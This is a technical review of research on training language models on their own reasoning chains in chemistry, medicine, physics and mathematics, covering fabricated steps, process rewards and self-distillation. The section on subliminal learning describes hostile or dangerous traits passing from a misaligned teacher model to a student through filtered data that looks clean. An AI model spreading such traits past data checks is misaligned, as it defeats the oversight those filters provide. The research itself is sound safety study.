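In chemistry, a program can check part of the reasoning. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) extracted every functional group (a small cluster of atoms, such as a carboxylic acid, that gives a molecule characteristic reactions) that a model mentioned in its reasoning. They counted a group as fabricated if it did not appear in the question, the model's answer or the reference answer. Chem-R, a chemistry model with 8 billion parameters, generated molecules from 3,300 written descriptions. It got 41% exactly right, but the reasoning for about 31% of those correct answers included at least one fabricated group. One chain of thought described nitrogen atoms in a molecule that has none.

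Reasoning chains with wrong answers scored almost the same for fabrication as chains with right ones, so filtering by answer would have done little to reduce fabrication in the data. The program recognises only explicit claims about structure, so the 31% excludes other kinds of error. *Chem-R* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports that human experts found the model's reasoning chemically sound, but experts who judge an argument as a whole may overlook a mention of a single chemical group that the molecule doesn't contain.

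Medicine has more human grading. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a rheumatoid arthritis study in which a model's diagnosis was right 95% of the time, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning chains. Even if every wrong diagnosis had a flawed chain, about two thirds of the right ones must have had one too.

Other clinicians were much more favourable in *MERLIN-DDx* (2026). They rated the reasons that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave for diagnoses in 42 hospital admissions, and found about 92% clinically valid. When the model had to justify a specific disease code, only 67% of its reasons supported the code. A clinician who reviewed 350 cases agreed with the answer key's diagnosis in 77.1% of them, so a verifier using that key would sometimes reject sound chains and accept bad ones.

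*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between scores for diagnosis and for clinical reasoning, across 3,033 combinations of patients and leading models. The reasoning score measured how closely a model's account matched an expert panel's. An account can match well overall and still contain a wrong step, so this result is compatible with the arthritis study. The correlation does suggest that these models seldom reach the right diagnosis through entirely wrong reasoning.

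### Rates in mathematics

Human graders have examined mathematical solutions in the most detail, and they find more false positives on harder problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had annotators check solutions step by step, ignoring slips that did not affect the answer. False positives were more common on olympiad problems than on school competition problems. On the hard AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics had a lower false-positive rate than a general 70-billion-parameter model, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. In self-training, the chains from the hardest questions are therefore the least reliable as well as the fewest.

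Stronger models produce fewer false positives but still produce some. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which every right answer from their small model had been a false positive, then gave them to leading models of 2025. False positives made up 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates apply only to questions chosen for being prone to false positives.

An older study, *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the extra solutions a smaller model can generate with the same compute make up for its extra errors. Google's Gemma2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters solved training problems, with the smaller model making three attempts for each one by the larger. The authors read 50 accepted solutions from each. The smaller model's false positive rate was 7 points higher on MATH and 2 points higher on the easier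 GSM8K, though with samples of 50, even the 7-point gap could easily be due to chance. Student models trained on the smaller model's solutions got more answers right than those trained on the larger model's, and a model judge found no more false positives in their work. The smaller model had solved more of the problems, and in more ways, which apparently outweighed its errors.

### Does training on wrong chains lower accuracy?

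If false positives taught a student bad reasoning, chains with wrong answers should teach it even worse reasoning. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 chains with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained separate copies of several models on the two sets. On mathematics tests, the copies trained on chains with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on chains with right answers. The table gives results on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, for training with the ordinary SFT loss.

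| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Right-answer chains | Wrong-answer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 14.4 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 16.2 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 27.2 | 24.0 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 24.5 | 32.7 | 32.1 |

The science results are weaker evidence than they look. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The two Qwen3 models started well below that, presumably because they often failed to give a usable answer, so part of their gain may come from learning to finish their answers. Only the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the Llama model ended clearly above chance. For those two, wrong reasoning chains were about as useful for training as correct ones.

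Wrong-answer chains even helped when added to right-answer ones. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on only 512 right-answer chains averaged 20.4% on five mathematics tests. Adding five wrong-answer chains for each right-answer one raised the average to 26.4%, though it also made the training set six times as large. The benefit shrank as the number of right-answer chains grew.

Yu and colleagues conclude that long chains mainly teach habits, such as splitting up a problem and continuing to work on it, while the facts come from what the model already knows. Other results on mathematical chains are consistent with this. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that wrong digits and wrong answers inside the steps did little to reduce what student models learned, but deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps reduced it a lot. In *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*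 (2025), removing mistaken approaches and calculation errors brought no further benefit.

An experiment with mazes went further and removed the connection between chain and problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) trained small models from scratch on maze solutions, along with a record of each step the search algorithm took to find them. A program can check every line of such a record. Models trained instead on records unrelated to their mazes performed about as well as the models with correct records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Models trained only on correct records still wrote invalid ones, even when their solutions were right.

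These experiments limit how much false positives can matter for accuracy in mathematics, where a chain with one wrong step still shows the student a lot of sound procedure. They don't cover an error that every chain repeats. Random errors differ from chain to chain, so training on many of them reinforces no particular mistake, but if a teacher always misstates the same constant, the student is repeatedly trained to misstate it. The maze models also had no prior knowledge to draw on, and no person would read the records they wrote as explanations.

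Flawed chains may still do harm, as *STaR*'s poor results at higher sampling temperatures suggest. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on such chains learns answers instead of methods, but they did not train a model to test this. The type of flaw may explain the disagreement. A long attempt that fails near the end still demonstrates a method, which a short chain that jumps to a remembered answer does not.

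### Better answers with worse explanations

A model's explanations may get worse even when its accuracy doesn't. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model, write two reasoning chains for each of 10,178 medical exam questions, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on only the chains that reached the right answer. On new questions, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, or from 74.7% to 84.1% when they took the most common of 64 answers. But a language model that judged each reasoning step separately found factual errors in 50.3% of steps, up from 30.6% before fine-tuning.

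Two clinical experts confirmed the direction of the result on 450 steps, without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the percentage of steps in which each expert found an error.

| | Qwen3-8B before training | Qwen3-8B after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 22.8 | 35.8 | 4.4 |
| Expert 2 | 23.7 | 36.6 | 8.3 |

The student's chains were far worse than the teacher's, so the student can't simply have copied the teacher's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues think it learned to write like an expert and filled in details it did not know. For example, in a chain that reached the right answer, it confused a kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. Cleaner training chains would not fix this, because the student lacks the knowledge.

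Filtering the student's own output by answer would not fix this either. On 784 questions that the model got right both before and after training, the judge flagged 22.1% of steps before and 37.5% after. The trained model wrote about seven steps per chain, so if errors occurred independently at the 37.5% rate, 96% of its chains with correct answers would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster, which lowers the figure, but keeping only flawless chains would still leave little to train on.

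Chains that the teacher wrote after seeing the correct option did a disproportionate share of the damage. They made up 4.3% of the training chains and covered questions the teacher could not otherwise solve often enough. Retraining without them cut the rise in errors by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points, on a sample of 500 questions.

The pattern also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and, more weakly, in Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Mistral-7B, which began with much lower accuracy and more errors, was an exception, because training improved its steps as well as its answers. A weak student model may thus improve at both until it can imitate an expert's style better than an expert's knowledge.

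An experiment by Li and colleagues helps to explain how a model can give a right answer with a wrong explanation. They took chemistry problems that Chem-R had solved, replaced correct functional groups in its reasoning with wrong ones, and had it answer again. Only 5.1% of 669 right answers became wrong, compared with 41.3% when they made the same change in the question. The model was evidently reading the molecule from the question, so most of what it wrote about functional groups had no effect on the answer.

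Other parts of the chain did affect the answer. Chem-R often drafts fragments of the molecule in SMILES notation before it answers, and replacing a draft with a wrong structure overturned 11.4% of right answers, twice as many as replacing functional groups in the same chains. False statements can therefore leave accuracy unchanged if the answer doesn't depend on them, but they would still mislead a chemist who reads the chain as a justification.

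### Rewarding steps as well as answers

Process supervision judges the steps of a reasoning chain as well as its result. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes outcome rewards, which give one score at the end of the chain, from process rewards, which give a score at the end of each step. Process rewards often come from a process reward model, trained to score steps. If a ten-step derivation goes wrong at step eight, an outcome reward penalises all ten steps alike, while a process reward can credit the first seven.

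In physics, keeping the correct steps from solutions with wrong answers would save a lot of usable work. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 11,586 olympiad problems, with three language models grading each step as well as the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.1% of the answers right but earned 49.6% of the credit for steps, and every other model also scored higher on steps than on answers. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) proposes a reward for small models in physics that is higher the later the first error comes in a chain.

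The first efforts to supervise reasoning steps used human labels. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding final answers with rewarding steps on grade-school mathematics. Rewarding answers alone gave a similar rate of right answers for less labelling work, but getting correct steps required human step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Their best system reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on about 800,000 human step labels. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of competition problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. They used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

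Few scientific projects can obtain so many labels. Mang and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 against it. This took one call to Gemini per problem, compared with about 200 to grade every step of every solution. They then used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose to 62.6%, compared with 26.7% after training on answers alone. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50, while harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions had become longer. However, 17.6% of the solutions with full marks were still false positives.

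Language models have known weaknesses as step checkers. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), for example, model graders gave full marks to solutions with scrambled steps because the final answer was right.

Programs are more reliable within the narrow range they cover. Li and colleagues continued Chem-R's training with a reward that paid for a right answer only if the chain contained no fabricated group:

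$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer right}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{no fabricated group}].$$

This is the accuracy part of their reward. Earlier training on answers alone had barely changed the share of fabricated claims, which was 22.1% before and 22.6% after. With the new reward it fell to 4.3%, and accuracy did not drop. The model also wrote its complete answer inside the chain more often, in 22% of chains instead of 14%. Li and colleagues warn that this could be a shortcut, in which the model first chooses a structure and then describes only groups that the structure contains.

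In physics, a chain could include code for each intermediate quantity, so that a program can recompute the numbers and check the units. This would catch the wrong kelvin conversion, provided the program has the right constant, but it would not catch the use of a law that doesn't apply if the calculation was correct. Formal proof languages such as Lean check every inference, but Wang and colleagues note that translating ordinary problems into them is difficult. Most scientific reasoning also depends on approximations and measured facts, which a proof checker has to accept as assumptions.

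### What expert checking buys

Expert review is affordable for small datasets. For *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), five chemists and chemical engineers each rated 15 chains at $10 a chain, or $750 in total. At that price, reviewing the 176 accepted chains in the 50-question example would cost $1,760, and reviewing 10,000 chains would cost $100,000. The raters judged whether the answer followed from the chain and whether the model explored alternatives, so checking every chemical claim would probably take longer and cost more.

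A laboratory that can't review every reasoning chain can review a random sample. If 30% of the chains are flawed, the rate in a sample of 75 will usually be within about 10 percentage points of that. This is precise enough to tell whether a few of the chains that pass the answer check are flawed or a third of them are.

It is less certain whether expert checking makes a better student model. Singh and colleagues found that a model learned more from generated solutions than from human ones, but they did not test generated reasoning chains that an expert had corrected. In *MERLIN-DDx*, clinicians found the same quality of reasoning with and without an automatic verification loop, which suggests that some checks add nothing a reader would notice.

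The closest evidence from scientific tasks comes from *CoT-Evo* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which used models as the checkers. It collected reasoning chains from several large models for chemistry and biology questions. Each chain was scored for its answer, length and use of relevant facts, and models then combined and rewrote the chains over several rounds. After training on the resulting chains, Qwen3-8B put the steps of laboratory protocols in exactly the right order 54.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% after training on the best unrevised chain from any of the models and 36.9% after training on the best of 21 from a single model.

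Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to better chains, which GPT-5 also rated higher. But rewriting also fixed many failed attempts, producing usable chains for about 73% of the biology questions, compared with 54% and 50% for the two alternatives, so the student had more questions to learn from. To isolate the value of a human check, a study would need to train two students on equal numbers of generated chains for the same questions, with one set approved by experts and the other checked only against the answer key. None of these studies made that comparison. The case for expert review currently rests more on the well-documented errors in the explanations than on accuracy.

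### Traits that pass through clean data

Even a filter that examines every step can miss something. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reports that a model can acquire a trait from text with no visible connection to it. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded any output that was not a plain list. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Lists from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

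Harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that gave hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions as a side effect of fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. A student trained on the rest gave hostile or dangerous answers about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the control models. In the version closest to self-training, the teacher wrote reasoning chains for grade-school mathematics problems. The student still acquired the trait, even though the team kept only chains that had right answers and showed no sign of it.

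The explanation lies in the shared starting point. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the original model, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction in which fine-tuning moved them and $\varepsilon$ is small. On some input, the teacher's output differs from the original's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If a student that starts at $\theta_0$ takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction $\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and $\Delta$ is

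$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore usually moves some way towards the teacher's change, and never away from it, whatever the input was about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights, because the same change in output then corresponds to unrelated changes in the weights. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits generally did not pass between different base models.

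The effect is also easy to disrupt. Later in 2025, Schrodi and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that it depends on a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. Excluding those tokens from the loss removed most of the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts alone usually suppressed it.

Self-training that restarts from the original model each round meets the condition of a shared base model from the second round on. A side effect of the first round could therefore pass into the second through chains that are entirely correct. Cloud and colleagues used thousands of examples and teachers deliberately given a strong trait, so a few hundred chains from a mildly changed teacher may transfer very little. A teacher from another model family avoids this risk, but its chains are less like what the student would write.

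## What happens when a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution?

Self-distillation trains a model using feedback on every token from a copy of itself that has read the solution. By contrast, checking the answer produces a single judgment of the whole chain of reasoning, and judging every step usually requires human labels or a trained reward model. Self-distillation needs no larger model, and some versions need no verifier, which makes it attractive to a laboratory with a few hundred worked solutions. But experiments from 2026 show that it can quickly improve a model on one kind of question while making it worse at others.

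### How the teacher copy scores each token

The student writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$. The teacher copy, which also sees privileged information $z$ such as a reference solution, gives its own next-token probabilities along that answer and writes no text itself. The loss adds up the divergence between the two over all positions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\big).$$

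Here $\bar\theta$ stands for the teacher's weights, which stay fixed during the step. Otherwise training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the solution.

Suppose the question asks for the half-life of a first-order reaction with a rate constant of 0.0231 per minute, and the student has written "half-life = 0.693". The reference solution divides 0.693 by the rate constant.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | log(teacher/student) |
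|---|---|---|---|
| × | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| / | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.85 |
| All others | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The divergence at this position is 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.3 × 0.85 ≈ 0.40. Training makes the student less likely to multiply and more likely to divide, and it changes little at positions where the two copies agree. GRPO would instead give every token of a wrong answer the same negative advantage, including those in the correct value 0.693.

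*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which Qwen3-8B wrote a Python function that listed the numbers from 1 to n, and the teacher copy then received the remark "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities differed from the student's at only a few tokens, mostly those that set the end of the range. Nobody had to supply a corrected program. The teacher only scores text the student has already written, which is much faster than generating new text, so it adds little time to a training step.

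### From rewritten answers to scored attempts

In an earlier form of the idea, the copy that had seen the solution wrote the training answers. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite each training answer in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten answers with ordinary SFT. These answers were closer to what the model would normally write, but the student was still learning from texts it had not produced itself.

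*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a task where a model must choose the right call to a software tool. SFT on the teacher's texts worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations, but scoring the student's own attempts worked best. The paper's method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), shows the teacher a worked answer and prompts it to respond in its own way.

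SDFT also raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 32.1% to 70.2% on chemistry questions from SciKnowEval, a collection of science questions. SFT on the same demonstrations raised it to 66.2%. The methods differed more in how much the model forgot. Its average on six general tests fell from 65.5% to 64.5% with SDFT and to 53.4% with SFT. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry demonstrations, so this result depended on a stronger model, although solutions written by experts could take their place.

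SDFT also avoided some of the damage that SFT does when the training answers contain no reasoning. On medical questions of this kind, SFT lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by 9%. The teacher is a reasoning model, so it still assigns high probability to writing out its reasoning.

The method depends on how well a model can use an example in its prompt, which is a problem for small models. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. Training with SDFT also took about four times as long as with SFT. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from teachers that had a text in their prompt, even though the students had none. Leaving the first few tokens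 of each answer out of the loss fixed this.

Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter and colleagues, needs a verifier but no reference solutions. The model tries each question several times, and the teacher's prompt includes one of the successful attempts, along with any error messages. Science questions produce no error messages, so if every attempt fails, the prompt contains nothing extra and the model learns nothing from that question, as in GRPO. The table shows the highest accuracy (%) that Qwen3-8B reached on SciKnowEval within one and five hours of training. The GRPO columns give the better of two versions.

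| | Before | GRPO, 1 h | SDPO, 1 h | GRPO, 5 h | SDPO, 5 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.2 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 80.9 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Biology | 30.8 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 59.9 | 56.8 |
| Materials science | 58.9 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 |

SDPO clearly outperformed GRPO in chemistry and roughly matched it elsewhere, with responses less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. Hübotter and colleagues show two answers to a question about how a molecule divides between octanol and water. The model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, repeated one calculation four times and chose the wrong option. The model trained with SDPO chose the right one in 764 tokens, but its answer was an informed guess that a chemist could not use as a calculation. It noted that such values typically lie between 2 and 3 and picked the only option in that range.

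On-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the method in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gives the teacher a reference solution. The paper tested it only on mathematics, with up to 30,000 training problems. At its best checkpoint, Qwen3-8B averaged 64.8% on three competitions, up from 61.8% before training and slightly above the 64.0% for GRPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained more, rising from 37.1% to 43.4%, whereas with GRPO it reached only 37.7%. OPSD used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

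He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, replaced the reference solution with the student's own attempt and a statement of whether it was right. In the first phase of their method, SD-Zero, the model learns to use this information through SFT on about 6,000 of its own successful revisions, written after a prompt to either start over or rephrase. In the second phase, the revising model becomes the teacher. On eight tests of mathematics and programming, the two phases together raised the average of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 49.8% to 60.3%, compared with 54.3% for rejection sampling and 53.1% for GRPO. Most of the gain came from the first phase, which is ordinary self-training on corrected mistakes and reached 57.6% alone. The second phase added 2.7 points and halved the length of the answers. The researchers did not test the method on science questions.

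### Correct chains without doubt

The shorter answers can come with worse reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains, solved only sometimes. The study varied what else the prompt contained and counted ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

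| In the prompt | Share correct | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Also the final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Also a solution with its full chain | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model had a full chain of reasoning to follow, it had little need to reconsider its steps and hardly ever did. A student has to solve the problem without that chain, so it may need to reconsider its steps more often than the teacher does.

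To test this, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct responses written without a solution in view, and another on 800 correct responses written with a solution in view. Both runs used ordinary SFT on finished texts, so they test the teacher's writing and not the token scores. Accuracy is in per cent.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
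| 800 responses written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| 800 responses written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

An answer check would have accepted all 1,600 responses. This is a warning for anyone who asks a model to write out the reasoning behind expert solutions, as *STaR* did with answers alone. The result is also consistent with the finding in medicine about reasoning chains written with the correct option visible.

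The two sets also differed in length. Responses written with the solution were about 2,000 tokens long and the others about 12,000, so the student saw far less exploration and checking as well as less doubt. Kim and colleagues therefore tried to isolate the effect of the doubt words in a GRPO run that gave a negative advantage to each of the ten words whenever the model wrote it, even if the answer was right. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing expressions of doubt does some harm. A matching penalty on ten common words unrelated to doubt would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from disrupting the model's writing in general.

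Self-distillation on the student's own attempts suppressed the same words. At these words, the divergence between teacher and student was 1.9 to 6.8 times its average, and it was largest at "Hmm". When Kim and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with SDPO and full solutions, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. With long reasoning enabled, accuracy fell by about 46% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and about 12% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

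One response from the model trained with SDPO shows how such errors arise. The problem was to count the ways of filling a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The model worked out that each column's digits must add up to 9 and the top row's digits to 8. It then counted ten choices for each column, left out the condition on the top row and answered 1,000. The model trained with GRPO repeatedly returned to the conditions and reached the correct answer, 45.

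Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues told the teacher to reason from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible. Its own responses then contained an average of 31 doubt words, up from 9 but still far below the 182 without a solution. Students trained with this teacher did slightly better but remained well below the original model. Showing the teacher only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning chain, limited the damage more.

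Freezing the teacher also helped. If the teacher's weights follow the student's, any increase in the student's confidence makes the teacher more confident too, and the effect grows with each round. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, however, a teacher that slowly followed the student worked better than a frozen one. Such a teacher can pass on what the student has learned, including its faults, so the better choice may depend on whether the student is improving.

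### Fewer problems and narrower gains

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between chemistry and mathematics to how varied the questions are. The 2,400 chemistry questions in SciKnowEval are of only six types: balancing reactions, counting molecular features, calculating molecular weights, predicting properties, choosing starting materials and predicting products. The test questions are of the same six types, so a model that has learned a short routine for each has little need to reconsider its reasoning.

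Qwen3-8B, with long reasoning switched off, was trained with SDPO or GRPO on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On AIME 2024 and MATH500, GRPO did better the more problems it trained on. SDPO lowered scores the most when it had the fewest problems, and even with the full collection of about 14,000, the model scored lower than it had before training.

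This experiment is the most relevant of the group for a scientist with 50 problems, although it covers only mathematics. The science results for SDPO and SDFT come from much larger sets, with roughly 2,000 questions for chemistry. Self-distillation looks best during training when the set is small, but its side effects may also be worst then.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, tested how training on one field affects accuracy in others. They trained Qwen3-8B with either SDPO or GRPO on one field at a time for 200 steps, repeated each run four times, and tested every model on all five fields. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, with SDPO before the slash and GRPO after it, except in the last column, which gives the average change in percentage points across the four fields the model did not train on.

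| Trained on | Biology | Chemistry | Materials | Physics | Tool use | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5 | 41.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 57.9 | |
| Biology | 52.5 / 51.0 | 36.7 / 42.1 | 32.6 / 60.5 | 37.8 / 59.9 | 58.9 / 59.6 | −12.8 / +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 27.1 / 31.1 | 77.7 / 68.9 | 36.0 / 62.3 | 46.6 / 60.3 | 30.6 / 59.1 | −16.6 / +1.6 |
| Materials | 33.0 / 26.9 | 47.0 / 46.1 | 73.5 / 76.2 | 45.3 / 61.7 | 35.1 / 59.1 | −7.1 / +1.2 |
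| Physics | 33.7 / 27.0 | 45.2 / 43.6 | 47.2 / 63.2 | 73.1 / 72.4 | 12.5 / 58.4 | −12.5 / +0.9 |
| Tool use | 38.1 / 30.4 | 46.9 / 41.9 | 56.6 / 54.3 | 51.7 / 54.8 | 53.5 / 66.3 | +0.9 / −2.1 |

When models were tested on the field they were trained on, SDPO and GRPO ended with similar scores in biology, materials science and physics. SDPO did better in chemistry, as it had in the experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, and GRPO did better in tool use. Outside the training field, training on any of the sciences with SDPO lowered the average score by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

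Losses vary widely between fields, which the averages don't show. After training on physics, SDPO's accuracy on tool use fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, but the four runs varied so widely that the size of this drop is very uncertain. Excluding tool use, the average loss in the other three sciences is about 17 points after training on biology, 13 after chemistry, and 2 after materials science or physics. For a physicist who doesn't need tool use, the loss would therefore be smaller than the last column suggests. The fall in materials science from 59.0% to 36.0% after training on chemistry is harder to dismiss, because the fields are closely related and guessing among four options would already give 25%.

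Hübotter and colleagues reported that SDPO caused less forgetting than GRPO. They tested instruction following, writing and general knowledge after training on programming problems, and the average score fell by only about one point. Those tests may have missed losses like those Adhinarta and colleagues found. The programming gains appeared on problems that were also in the training set and did not carry over to new ones.

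### Does the teacher need the right solution?

If self-distillation works by passing on the solution's content, it should fail when the teacher sees the wrong solution. Adhinarta and colleagues trained OPSD students with a teacher that saw the problem's reference solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem.

They also varied the teacher's thinking mode. Qwen3 models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, or answer directly. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the teacher had thinking mode on and the student had it off, so the teacher differed from the student in two ways. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, in per cent, at the best checkpoint for each test mode.

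| Teacher's mode | What the teacher saw | Tested with thinking on | Tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| Thinking on | The problem's own solution | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| Thinking on | No solution | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Thinking on | Another problem's solution | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Thinking off | The problem's own solution | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Thinking off | No solution | 64.5 | 20.4 |
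| Thinking off | Another problem's solution | 64.9 | 19.1 |

Showing the teacher the right solution gave no advantage over showing it a wrong one in any column of the results. When the teacher had thinking switched on and the student answered with thinking off, the student improved a lot, and it improved most when the teacher saw no solution. The student had learned to write long chains of reasoning even with thinking off, when it should write none. In up to 70% of answers with thinking off, students wrote the marker that closes a thinking block, although the prompt had already closed it.

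Across all model sizes and test modes, the problem's own solution gave the best average in only three of 18 comparisons, each time by less than a point. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) similarly found that OPSD helped models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters only when the reasoning modes of teacher and student were compatible in particular ways. Otherwise it led to longer answers with no benefit, a steady loss of accuracy or a complete collapse.

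The solution has little effect here, although a full chain changed the teacher's behaviour a lot in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that their teacher wrote its own text, while this one scores text written by the student. The words already written narrow down what can come next, whether or not the teacher knows the solution. The form of the solution probably matters too, since a final write-up without its chain also had little effect on how Kim and colleagues' model wrote.

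The test with swapped solutions used mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B could often solve with thinking on. The solution therefore held little that the model could not work out, so the test does not show that privileged information is always useless. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the opposite case by training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its pre-training. The model answered none correctly before this training, 80% after SFT and 89% after SDFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, it reached 80% with SFT and 98% with SDFT.

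In this experiment, the student reached 89% accuracy when its teacher saw both the article and the answer, and 75% when the teacher saw only the article. GPT-5 wrote about a hundred training questions per article, so the result does not show that a model can learn a fact from a single mention. But it suggests that self-distillation may be more useful for adding new scientific facts than for improving a skill the model already has.

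### Does training push in the right direction?

The theoretical case for self-distillation assumes that reading the solution turns the model into an ideal teacher, one that gets more answers right but otherwise stays as close as possible to the student. With $R(y) = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this ideal teacher is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

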